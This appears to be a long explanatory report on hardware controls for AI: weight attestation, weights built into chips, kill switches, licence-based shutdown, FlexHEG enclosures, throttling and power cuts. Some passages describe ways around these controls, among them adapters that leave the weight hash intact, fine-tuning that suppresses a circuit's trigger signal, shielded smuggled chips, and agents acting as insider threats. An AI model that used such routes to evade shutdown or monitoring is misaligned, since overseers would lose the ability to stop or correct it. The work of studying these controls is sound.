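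Once the weights are loaded into rewritable memory, a program with write permission there can change them. The measurement register will still hold the hash of the approved file, because nothing has measured the altered copy. A trusted execution environment can keep many programs away from that memory, but it does not hash the weights again. Rajwade ends his article by promising "verifying integrity at every clock cycle", but the attestation he describes takes place before the work begins.

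### What current chips cover

Caliptra also does its main work at start-up. According to CHIPS Alliance, it boots and builds its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds, then waits for requests. Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA founded the project. Google and Microsoft have committed to putting it in the cloud chips they design, and AMD in its server chips. In its simpler mode, Caliptra stores and reports measurements while the surrounding chip runs its own start-up. A second mode, added in version 2.0 in July 2025, makes Caliptra the root of trust for the whole chip and adds secure boot. Both modes cover code and configuration, such as whether someone has switched on debugging features that expose a customer's data.

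NVIDIA's list of what its AI chips measure includes hardware settings, firmware, start-up and running states, driver microcode and some signed proprietary data, but not a model's weights. NVIDIA also produces the reference values when it builds each driver and firmware version, so they can't include the hash of a model that a customer chooses later. Rajwade writes that an attestation report includes a hash of the weights, but for that the customer has to add a measured program that hashes them.

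Google's Titan chip and Microsoft's Cerberus chip do a similar job for whole servers. According to Rajwade, Titan identifies the machine and measures its firmware and configuration, while Cerberus keeps customers' work off a machine until its firmware and software pass inspection.

| Component | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Security chip | Start-up programs, and the owner's settings |
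| Caliptra | Block inside a larger chip | Code and configuration that the chip boots |
| NVIDIA attestation | Function of its AI chips | Hardware settings, firmware, driver microcode, device states |
| Google Titan | Security chip in a server | Server firmware and configuration |
| Microsoft Cerberus | Security chip in a server | Server firmware and software |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Software tool and file standard | Weights, configuration, tokenizer and related files |

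The hardware in this table checks the machine, and only one entry, which is software, checks the model. Engineers could combine the two checks with existing techniques. Sharif proposes something close to this in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Developers would sign weights and tie signing keys to particular deployed models, partly so that customers could tell when a provider had quietly substituted a weaker model. The draft has no official standing.

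### An approved model can still be unsafe

A matching hash shows that a model's weights are the ones somebody approved. Whether they are safe depends on how well that person judged them. The math verifies only that two files are identical, so Rajwade overstates what attestation does when he writes, "You aren't guessing if the model is safe; you are verifying it with math." Google (2025) is more careful, calling a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" and describing verifying its integrity and origin as a first step towards trusting it.

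If the approved model has a fault, the check passes the model with the fault intact. Sharif cites 2025 research that reported an 88.7% success rate in planting malicious changes in compressed models that still passed standard security checks. If a publisher unknowingly signs such a model, every customer's machine will confirm the tampered version as genuine. A company with a fine-tuning service faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it may produce thousands of variants for customers. If its system signs each one automatically, the signature shows only that the variant came from the company. Such a system would have signed the Llama model that Wang and colleagues made more harmful using data that passed a content filter.

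Other things shape a model's behaviour without touching the file of weights. An adapter, such as one made by low-rank adaptation, is a separate small file. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter supplies two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, and the chip computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

A typical adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers might add 131,072 numbers to the original 16.8 million, less than 1%. If the operator keeps the adapter separate, $W$ still matches its approved hash while the model behaves according to $W'$. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used adapter training in the experiments that weakened Llama-3-8B's refusals.

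A wider manifest could include adapters, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, and the list of tools an agent may use. These all exist before the model starts, so someone can approve them in advance, which isn't possible for what a user will type, which web pages an agent will read, or what notes it will store for later sessions. The machine could check that a signed filter handles this later material, but not that the filter will recognise every harmful case.

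All these checks depend on who holds the signing key. On an OpenTitan chip, the owner signs everything after the ROM extension, so an AI company that owns its machines can approve a different model without changing the hardware. The checks protect the company from intruders who don't have its key, but they don't limit the company itself unless someone outside it holds the key that approves the loading program and the weights. The maker can also extend an owner's control at the factory. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* allows the maker to install keys that let certain owners act as the maker, which gives them control of the earlier stages too.

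A leaked key is hard to withdraw. OpenTitan provides several key slots so that the maker can mark one as revoked, but this protects only chips made after the maker learns of the leak. A signature on a model also stays valid after researchers find a dangerous flaw in the model. OpenTitan lets the owner set a minimum version for start-up software, and the chip rejects anything older. A signed manifest for weights would need a similar rule to keep a withdrawn model from loading.

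### Weights built into the chip

Loading is the weak point because it puts the weights into memory that software can change. Taalas, a Canadian company, makes a chip that skips this step. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder Bajic, presents the chip, called the HC1, which has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. Speaking for Taalas, Kharya told The Next Platform (2026) that the weights are in mask ROM. The design is meant to increase speed and reduce cost. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, which by its own comparison is nearly ten times faster than its competitors.

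The argument from fine-tuning holds literally for the built-in weights, because no training run can alter them and there is no file to swap. A software update can't replace the model either, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

Yet much of the model's behaviour remains adjustable. Alongside the mask ROM, the HC1 has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory that holds adapters and the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. Bajic lists support for fine-tuning through low-rank adapters as a feature, along with an adjustable limit on how much text the model can take in. The chip can therefore compute with $W + BA$ even though $W$ is permanent. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not use Taalas's hardware, but Llama-3-8B is closely related to the model in the HC1, so the same arithmetic would probably have a similar effect there.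 Prompts and tools also work as they do with any other model. A manufacturer could leave adapters out, or have the chip accept only signed ones, but customers would then lose some of the flexibility that Taalas advertises.

Permanent weights also make a model's faults permanent. If the built-in model is found to help with a dangerous task, the operator can filter its answers, try to correct it with an adapter, or replace the chip. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into hardware. The operator of an ordinary chip can load a corrected model in minutes.

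Establishing which model the chip contains also takes some care. Taalas compressed Llama's weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which Bajic acknowledges lowered the quality of the answers somewhat. The HC1 doesn't run the exact weights Meta released, so safety tests on Meta's version may not apply to it. Text from an HC1 looks like text from any other machine running the model, so a remote customer needs an attestation from the chip or has to take the operator's word that the chip produced it.

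So far the approach applies to small models. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Bajic said in February 2026 that a leading-edge model would follow on a second generation of chips, with deployment planned for winter. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026), and the German article *AMD-Aktie* (2026) reports that AMD announced the completion of the purchase on 17 November. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct processors, which load their weights into rewritable memory. Any part of a model that runs on those processors would still need a check at loading.

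## How would a shutdown mechanism in a chip work?

Checking a model's weights when they load can keep an unapproved model from starting, but it can't stop one that is already running. To stop a running model, a chip needs a circuit that can halt its work and a rule for when to halt. One option is a kill signal, a command that stops the chip. Petrie chose a dead man's switch instead, because a kill signal can't reach a chip that a smuggler has shielded and disconnected.

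The same isolation blocks the permission that a dead man's switch needs, so the smuggler's chip halts when its current permission expires. The drawback is that every honest user must also keep receiving permission, whereas a chip with a kill signal needs no messages until somebody wants to stop it.

A kill signal therefore better suits a data centre whose operator wants to stop a misbehaving model quickly. Forzani (2026) designed a circuit for this in an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message. The circuit inspects data on its way to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model, and checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip. It uses a counter to reject re-sent messages. If the message is genuine, the circuit disables the processor or slows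 it down. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about one microsecond at 1.41 GHz, the speed of NVIDIA's A100 chip.

The message still has to travel through a machine that the model or a hostile operator may control. Forzani tried disguising it as ordinary sentences to make it harder to find and block, but a statistical test of how natural the text looked could detect them.

### One cycle of an off-switch

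Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across a chip. Each has its own usage allowance and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. A block goes through the following cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the allowance is zero and the block's part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, using a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
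3. The chip sends the number out, probably through its owner, to the authority that issues licences.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature with the public key in its mask ROM. If the licence is genuine and matches the number, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Computing uses up the allowance, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

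That logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the switch stops, data no longer reaches its destination and the whole computation goes wrong.

The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences, so the chance that a new 128-bit number matches any earlier one is about 1 in $10^{26}$. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

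Starting from zero also helps against theft. A thief has to unplug a chip to move it, which erases its allowance, and any licence issued before the move won't work because it matches an old random number. But honest operators also need a new licence for each chip after every power cut.

The exchange needs an outgoing channel as well as an incoming one. Petrie estimates that the random numbers come to about 10 kB, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks; 10,000 blocks would need 160 kB. Both amounts are small, but an operator who has cut a data centre off from the internet to protect its secrets may not want any data to leave.

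The blocks themselves are cheap. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also protects against electrical interference and against leaking information through its power use. But even blocks five times as large would together take up only 2.5% of the chip. Fitting thousands of them into the layout may be a bigger drawback than the space they take up, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

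As future work, Petrie suggests issuing licences for specific model weights, which would combine the off-switch with the kind of check that a root of trust makes at loading.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

When the authority refuses to renew a licence, the chip can still spend what remains of its allowance. If $A$ is the number of operations left, $r$ is the number the chip performs per hour at full speed, and $u$ is the fraction of full speed at which it is working, it will run for

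$$T = \frac{A}{r\,u}$$

hours. A chip at half load therefore lasts twice as long as a busy one. Petrie's estimate of the number of licences assumes two a day, so each would cover half a day of full-speed work. He also recommends licences that last for days in case the network fails, for which three days can serve as an example. If each chip renews just as its old allowance runs out, the times are as follows.

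| Licence | Longest run after refusal, fully busy | Average run, fully busy | Longest run at half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-day | 12 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Three-day | 72 hours | 36 hours | 6 days |

A careful operator would renew earlier than that. If a chip has four hours left when it receives a new 12-hour licence, it can run for another 16 hours even if the authority refuses to renew it right afterwards. The authority also has to limit how many licences it issues to a chip at once, or the owner could build up a much larger reserve.

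The reserve that delays a shutdown also keeps honest users working through a network failure. Suppose a data centre's chips are fully busy and their renewals are spread evenly over time. With half-day licences, a six-hour failure would stop half the chips and a 12-hour failure would stop them all. With three-day licences, a 12-hour failure would stop only a sixth of them. Even losing a sixth could halt a large job, because many chips work on it together.

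Shortening the licence makes both effects stronger. If chips needed a message every minute, as Nitzberg described, a stolen chip would stop almost at once, but a whole data centre would also stop whenever its connection dropped for slightly more than a minute. Petrie suggests backup ways to deliver licences, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. These help with three-day licences and might just help with half-day ones, but nobody could deliver a storage device every minute.

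The authority's own systems would also have to be very reliable. Issuing two licences a day for each of 1,000 blocks on a million chips would require about 23,000 signatures per second. If the signing service failed for longer than the chips' reserves lasted, every chip would stop.

### Licences on chips that already exist

Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem by putting the licence check in firmware, which a manufacturer can update on chips it has already sold.

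Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. After secure boot, the firmware checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than the last one used. If so, it records the new number and lets the chip run until the allowance is used up. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which is about 8.2 days at the A100's 1.41 GHz. The clock ticks even when a chip has little to do, so this allowance works more like a time limit than the allowance in the 2025 design, which counts operations.

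The main difficulty is keeping a record of used licences, since the owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny links that a chip can permanently change, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years, so the chip could run for up to 18 days after being refused a new one. The chip could avoid keeping a record by sending a fresh random number with each request, as the later design does, but it would then have to exchange messages whenever it starts.

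Without fresh random numbers, owners could also save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Ten licences of the size in Petrie's example would keep a chip running for 82 days. He proposes that, before issuing more licences, regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 already has the most important security features for this scheme, though he couldn't tell how much free protected memory it has. His rough estimate was three months of engineering for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Both estimates start once the manufacturer agrees to help, which is necessary because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches, so it is unlikely to help unless a government requires it to or offers something in return. As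 one incentive, Petrie suggests permission to sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

Chip makers have restricted their products in related ways. In 2021 NVIDIA introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining, and Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which keeps some of a processor's features locked until the customer pays. He reports that RAND has described a similar scheme for AI chips, in which a chip would fall to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The NVIDIA and Intel products show that manufacturers can build such locks into chips and sell them. Their purpose is commercial, though, and bypassing a payment lock does much less harm than bypassing an emergency stop.

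### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Licences of this kind control whether a chip can work at all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could apply more detailed rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a smaller guarantee processor. This processor could inspect all data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world, and block the chip if they broke a rule. A rule might limit the total computation used to train a model, or allow a model to run only with particular safeguards in place.

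The same hardware could act as a dead man's switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip if it missed a regular firmware update, for example one every three months. A chip updated just before the updates stopped could then run for another three months, which is far too long in an emergency, but the interval is adjustable.

David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wants a much faster mechanism. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, he said that an authority should be able to change the rules about every ten minutes, so that the mechanism could help in an AI catastrophe (Dalrymple, 2025). It should also work in a data centre that lets data in but not out, perhaps by receiving signed rules from a broadcast. That would satisfy an operator who objected to the outgoing random numbers in the off-switch design. However, a chip shielded from the broadcast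 would never receive a new rule. To stop such a chip, all chips would have to shut down whenever they missed an update, so a broadcast failure of slightly more than ten minutes would halt every chip.

The guarantee processor has to handle a lot of data to enforce its rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider placing it directly on a path that the chip's data must take, which they call an interlock. They estimate the work needed to encrypt traffic at three possible points on an H100.

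| Traffic to protect | Data per second | Work, as a share of the H100's computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its main memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Between the chip and its neighbours | 900 GB | 3% |
| Between the chip and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

The network card is the easiest place to start because it is a separate part that a server's owner can replace. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary. But a model that fits inside one server may send little through the card besides questions and answers, so the card would also have to read the chip's memory to check what the model was doing.

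The enclosure is also hard to engineer because it has to keep people out while letting heat escape. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne consider letting air through a metal foam or passing the heat from one closed liquid loop to another. They would prefer never to reopen the enclosure after sealing it, which would make repairs difficult. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but it needs spare chips inside to replace those that fail.

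Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a FlexHEG is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Dalrymple divided the task into six smaller problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani's design leaves the chip running but restricts its access to data. Chips that run language models spend much of their time moving numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them. The L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip, keeps numbers that the circuits may soon need again. Making the cache smaller or slower makes the circuits wait longer for data.

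The researchers tested this in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle, using the settings of an NVIDIA A100. They used calculations from three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. A language model reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes its answer token by token (decode). The table shows how much performance fell in each stage when the chip had an eighth of the normal amount of a resource or, for cache delay, eight times the normal delay.

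| What the circuit restricts | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache responds | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory, a smaller store beside the processing units | 63% | 17% |

Performance here is the inverse of running time, so an 80% loss makes the work take $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times as long, and a 63% loss makes it take 2.7 times as long. No single restriction in the table slows both stages severely. To slow a model's whole reply fivefold, a controller would have to shrink the cache while the model reads and add the delay while it writes, or apply both at once.

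This selectivity limits the effect on other software. Ma and Forzani ran six programs from scientific computing, graphics and other fields, and most slowed far less than the language models did. The exception, a program that relied heavily on shared memory, slowed considerably when the circuit restricted that memory. Switching off some of the processing units, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. The shared-memory restriction comes from *The AI Kill Switch*, a thesis by Malek (2026), a member of the same team.

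The circuits change their settings in one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. With the shared-memory restriction, it took about 5,000 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's speed. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds, because data already in the closed-off part of the cache stays usable until new data replaces it. The paper gives this time as about 50 milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times too long. The team measured these times only while the model was reading a prompt. Both are very short compared with the time a model takes to reply. Even Taalas's HC1, which produces 17,000 tokens per second, takes about 59 microseconds per token.

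A slowed model still finishes its task, but a harmful task that normally took an hour would take five if computing speed were the only limit. Ma and Forzani consider slowing the model useful because it gives people time to investigate, and because a doubtful case may not justify a complete stop. The circuits would help little against a task that needs only a few minutes of computing, or against an operator with five times as many chips.

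### Cutting the power

A data centre's operator can stop any chip by cutting its power, which doesn't require redesigning the chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats data centre controls as one way to restrict AI work, listing limits on the connections between chips alongside chip kill switches.

To cut the power, somebody must know where the chips are and be able to reach the supply. Data centres usually have backup batteries and generators, so that person has to turn those off as well. Cutting the power also stops everything else on the same supply, including harmless work and perhaps the systems people are using to deal with the emergency.

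Cutting the power stops an ordinary chip only until the power returns, and the model's weights are still on disk. On a chip with Petrie's security blocks, a power cut would reset the allowance to zero, so briefly cutting the power and refusing to issue new licences would stop the chip at once and keep it stopped. This avoids the wait of 12 or 72 hours, but only where somebody can reach the power supply.

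Cloud companies can take the less drastic step of suspending a customer's account or withdrawing its access to AI chips while other customers carry on. Ansari notes that they already do this widely. Neither measure affects chips that the customer owns, and the customer can move to another provider.

### What people have built so far

Ansari sorted 20 kinds of hardware control by how close they are to use, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". He rates suspending cloud accounts as "currently deployable". He puts off-switches in chips, remote disabling, hardware-enforced licences and FlexHEGs under "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He also rates remote disabling as politically speculative, because many countries would object to a foreign power being able to turn off their chips.

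Some parts of these systems exist. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four devices with the highest FIPS-140 rating, an official certification for the physical protection of cryptographic hardware. Their enclosures protect small processors that handle keys, and somebody would have to adapt them to the size and heat of an AI chip. There are also two relevant prototypes, though neither halts a chip. Petrie and Aarne also mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. The Mithril Security demonstration controls access to a model. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a scenario for it in which a company lends a valuable model to a customer whom it doesn't trust with the weights, and the model runs on the customer's own machines.

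The newest shutdown designs have been tested only in software. Forzani's thesis appeared six days after Ansari's April 2026 paper. He wrote his kill switch in the code engineers use to describe circuits and verified it on two small graphics-chip designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The tests confirmed that the switch accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The throttling simulations followed in July. Both projects offer more evidence than a written proposal, but a manufacturer would still have to build the circuits into a full-sized AI chip and test them there.

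Getting a new feature into most chips takes years even after the design is ready. Ansari cites the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. That makes five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne got a similar result with a different calculation, allowing one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers had started when their report came out in April 2025, they would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033.

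Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they focused heavily on parts that owners could add to existing machines. The integrated version can't be ready by then. Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded research programme to develop the technology in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

The table below compares the mechanisms. The times for licences assume a fully busy chip that has just renewed.

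| Mechanism | What it stops | How fast | What it needs | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Everything on the same supply | As soon as main and backup power are off | A known location and access to the supply | Existing equipment |
| Cloud account suspension | One customer's work | When the provider acts | A cooperative provider | In commercial use |
| Kill signal in the chip | All work on the chip, or its normal speed | About 1 microsecond after the message arrives | New chips and a message that gets through | Circuit design tested in software |
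| Throttling | Nothing completely; AI work takes up to five times as long | 3.5 to 57 microseconds after the command takes effect | New chips and a trusted source of commands | Simulation |
| Firmware licences | All work on the chip | Up to 8.2 days with the example licence | An update signed by the manufacturer, and some protected memory | Proposal for existing chips |
| Security blocks | All work on the chip | Up to 12 hours with half-day licences, 72 with three-day ones | New chips and regular messages in both directions | Proposal with a detailed design |
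| FlexHEG | Work that breaks a rule, or all work on the chip | From ten minutes to three months, depending on the update interval | A guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure and regular updates | Proposal, with prototypes of some parts |

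## Does immunity to fine-tuning make a constraint effective?

The simple argument for hardware leaves out several conditions that a limit must meet before it prevents any harm. The sound part of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights.
2. The rule that a circuit enforces does not depend on the weights.
3. Therefore, fine-tuning does not change the circuit's rule.

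Both premises are true of a chip like Petrie's, and the conclusion follows from them. But advocates of hardware usually want to conclude that the circuit will prevent harm by a fine-tuned model, and for that they need four more premises:

4. The model runs on hardware that contains the circuit.
5. The circuit's rule covers the harm in question.
6. The trigger, meaning the event or decision that makes the circuit act, occurs when it should.
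7. Nobody can alter the device, replace it, or misuse the keys that control it.

Each of these premises can fail even if the circuit is never altered. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on an older chip makes premise 4 false. A licensed customer who asks for help with a fraud makes premise 5 false, because a licence counter limits only the amount of computing. Premise 6 fails if nobody notices the fraud in time to withhold the next licence. An attacker needs only one of the four to fail and will look for the weakest.

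### A fixed rule can depend on a trained signal

Fine-tuning can also defeat a circuit without changing its rule. A circuit applies a rule $R$ to some measurement $m$. If the measurement depends on how the model behaves, it depends on the weights $w$, and the circuit's action is

$$R(m(w))$$

Fine-tuning can change $m(w)$ even though it can't change $R$. Suppose a developer trains a model to produce a warning word whenever a request is dangerous, and builds a circuit that halts the chip when that word appears. If someone then fine-tunes the model until it no longer produces the word, the circuit will still work but will never halt the chip.

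Petrie's counter avoids this problem because every operation lowers it, whatever the model is computing. But training can still affect how much the counter restrains the model. If fine-tuning teaches a model to solve a problem in 500 tokens instead of 1,000, the same allowance covers about twice as many solutions.

### Why a file permission also survives fine-tuning

Premise 2 is true of any rule that lies outside the weights. Suppose a company runs an agent under a computer account that can't open the payroll files, and someone fine-tunes the model to keep trying to open them. The operating system still blocks it, because access depends on the account's permissions, not on the weights. Fine-tuning also wouldn't remove a network block on outside websites or a bank's limit on spending with the agent's payment card.

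Fine-tuning a model changes neither a circuit nor a file permission, so immunity to fine-tuning is no reason to prefer the circuit. A circuit is preferable because somebody may control the software. An administrator, or an agent with an administrator's privileges, can change a file permission with one command.

According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, closing the lid of a recent MacBook disconnects the microphone through hardware alone. Apple designed this to stop any software from using the microphone, including the most privileged parts of the operating system and the firmware. Fine-tuning an AI model wouldn't change a software microphone setting either, but an intruder with those privileges could. The hardware disconnect gives no protection while the lid is open.

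Access control traditionally assumes that an accountable person starts each program, so a system that trusts the person can trust the program too. Ma and Forzani worry about agents as insider threats because trusting the person no longer justifies trusting the program when the program is an agent.

A limit can be out of an agent's reach without being in hardware. For example, a network block can run as software on a second computer that the agent has no access to. The block then holds even if the agent takes over its own computer, although the people who run the second one can still remove it.

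The table below assumes that nobody has leaked a signing key, that the software has no flaws an intruder could use, and that the fine-tuner can only submit training examples.

| Constraint | User | Fine-tuner | Model with administrator's access | Operator | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Can't change it, but may find a prompt that gets round it | Can change it | Can change it if the weights are on that machine | Can change it if they hold the weights | Can't |
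| File permission on the same machine | Can't | Can't | Can change it | Can change it | Can't |
| Network block on a separate machine | Can't | Can't | Can't without access to that machine | Can change it | Can't |
| Limit in signed firmware | Can't | Can't | Can't | Can't, but may decline updates | Can change it by signing an update |
| Limit in a circuit | Can't | Can't | Can't | Only by tampering with the chip or using another | Only in new chips |

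A customer who uses a fine-tuning service to weaken a model can change only the trained refusal, so the other four limits will survive. Only the limits in firmware and circuits have much chance of holding against Petrie's smuggler, who operates the machine.

### What a circuit can measure

A circuit can count operations, time a signal, or compare a voltage with a fixed value, but it has no comparable way to measure deceit, intent or the meaning of a text.

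Suppose one person asks a model how to tell whether an email from a bank is genuine, and another asks it to write an email that poses as a bank and steals passwords. The requests are equally long and each answer runs to 500 tokens. A model like Llama 3 70B performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so either answer costs about

$$2 \times 70{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 500 = 7 \times 10^{13}$$

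operations. The chip also reads the same weights from memory for both and draws almost the same power. A counter with enough allowance for the helpful answer has enough for the fraudulent one.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes a ratio that can put a number on this failure. Let $O$ be whether an answer is really harmful and $M$ be what a safeguard reports about it. The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about harm before anyone looks at the report, and the mutual information $I(O;M)$ is how much of that uncertainty the report removes. The ratio is

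$$\frac{I(O;M)}{H(O)}$$

If half the answers are harmful, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. The operation counter gives the same reading for both kinds of answer, so it removes no uncertainty and its ratio is 0. A text filter that judged 90% of each kind correctly would remove 0.53 bits, for a ratio of 0.53.

Young argues that no specification of harm is complete, because the ratio can never reach 1 for an ambiguous concept. The mathematics alone doesn't establish this. The ratio falls below 1 exactly when the specification leaves some cases uncertain, so anyone who thought a specification could settle every case would reject the argument's premise. The conclusion is still plausible because, as Young points out, medicine has failed to specify harm fully after millennia of trying. But incomplete specification is as much a problem for circuits as for training, because a circuit's rule is also a specification.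 Young responds by having hardware limit physical quantities and leaving the definition of harm to software.

An engineer could build a text filter into the chip, since the counter can't distinguish text by its meaning. Ma and Forzani mention classifying a model's behaviour on the chip as one way to trigger their throttling, though they say this depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. But a filter that classifies text by meaning is itself a trained model. Storing its weights in read-only memory would protect them from fine-tuning and would also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

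Physical measurements are much more useful when the harm itself requires a large amount of something.

| What the circuit measures | Harm it can limit | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Training a very large model, or running a fraud on a huge scale | Whether a particular answer is harmful |
| Data leaving the machine | Theft of the weights | Whether a short message is harmful |
| Electrical power | Overheating, or heavy computing that nobody declared | What the computing is for |
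| Speed, force and reach of a robot | Violent collisions | Whether a gentle movement is dangerous where it happens |

A circuit that lets no more than 1 MB per second leave a machine would slow the theft of a model's weights but hardly limit the model's use for writing fraudulent emails. A thief would need about 39 hours to copy 140 GB of weights through it, which gives the owner time to notice. A 500-token answer takes up only about 2 kB, so the same connection could carry 500 of them every second.

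A limit on operations does restrict the scale of the fraud. With $10^{17}$ operations a day, the model could write about 1,400 emails of that length, rather than a million. The same limit would also prevent an honest company from using the model to write a million emails a day.

A model might also try to make better use of the resources the circuit still allows it. Ma and Forzani argue that it would gain little by rewriting its own low-level programs, because the ones they simulated already adapt to scarce resources. It could switch to a smaller model, but they count that as a success, since the aim is to reduce ability. That reasoning works only for harms that need the larger model, and many small models can write a convincing fake email.

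### What happened when software replaced interlocks

In a well-documented case from radiation therapy, physical limits succeeded where software failed. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, because a metal part in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. That part sat on a turntable with the equipment for electron treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the stronger beam with nothing to weaken it.

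Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running unless some condition holds. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL did not duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of their function. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

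One of these accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished editing within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, when the software could miss a change. As a result, it moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam at its X-ray settings. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations estimated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months after the accident.

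The Therac-20 had the same software error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that new students kept blowing the machine's fuses and tripping its breakers, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced these failures to unusual editing sequences that triggered the bug. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but the same programming error is rarely seen running both with and without an independent physical check.

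The interlocks worked because the missing premises held for them. The beam could come only from the machine that contained the circuits. The harm had a simple physical cause that a circuit could detect. Keeping the beam off was safe, at least for the moment, and nobody was trying to defeat the protection. A chip that runs a language model may have none of these advantages.

Even here, physical devices could give false readings. The Therac-25 measured the dose with ion chambers, which detect radiation by the electric charge it produces in a gas. The beam at Tyler was so intense that it saturated them, and the display showed 6 units of radiation when the operator had asked for 202. She thought the patient had received too little and pressed the key to continue, which gave him a second dose. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers have to design for the worst case, and for a sensor this means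 an input far beyond its normal range.

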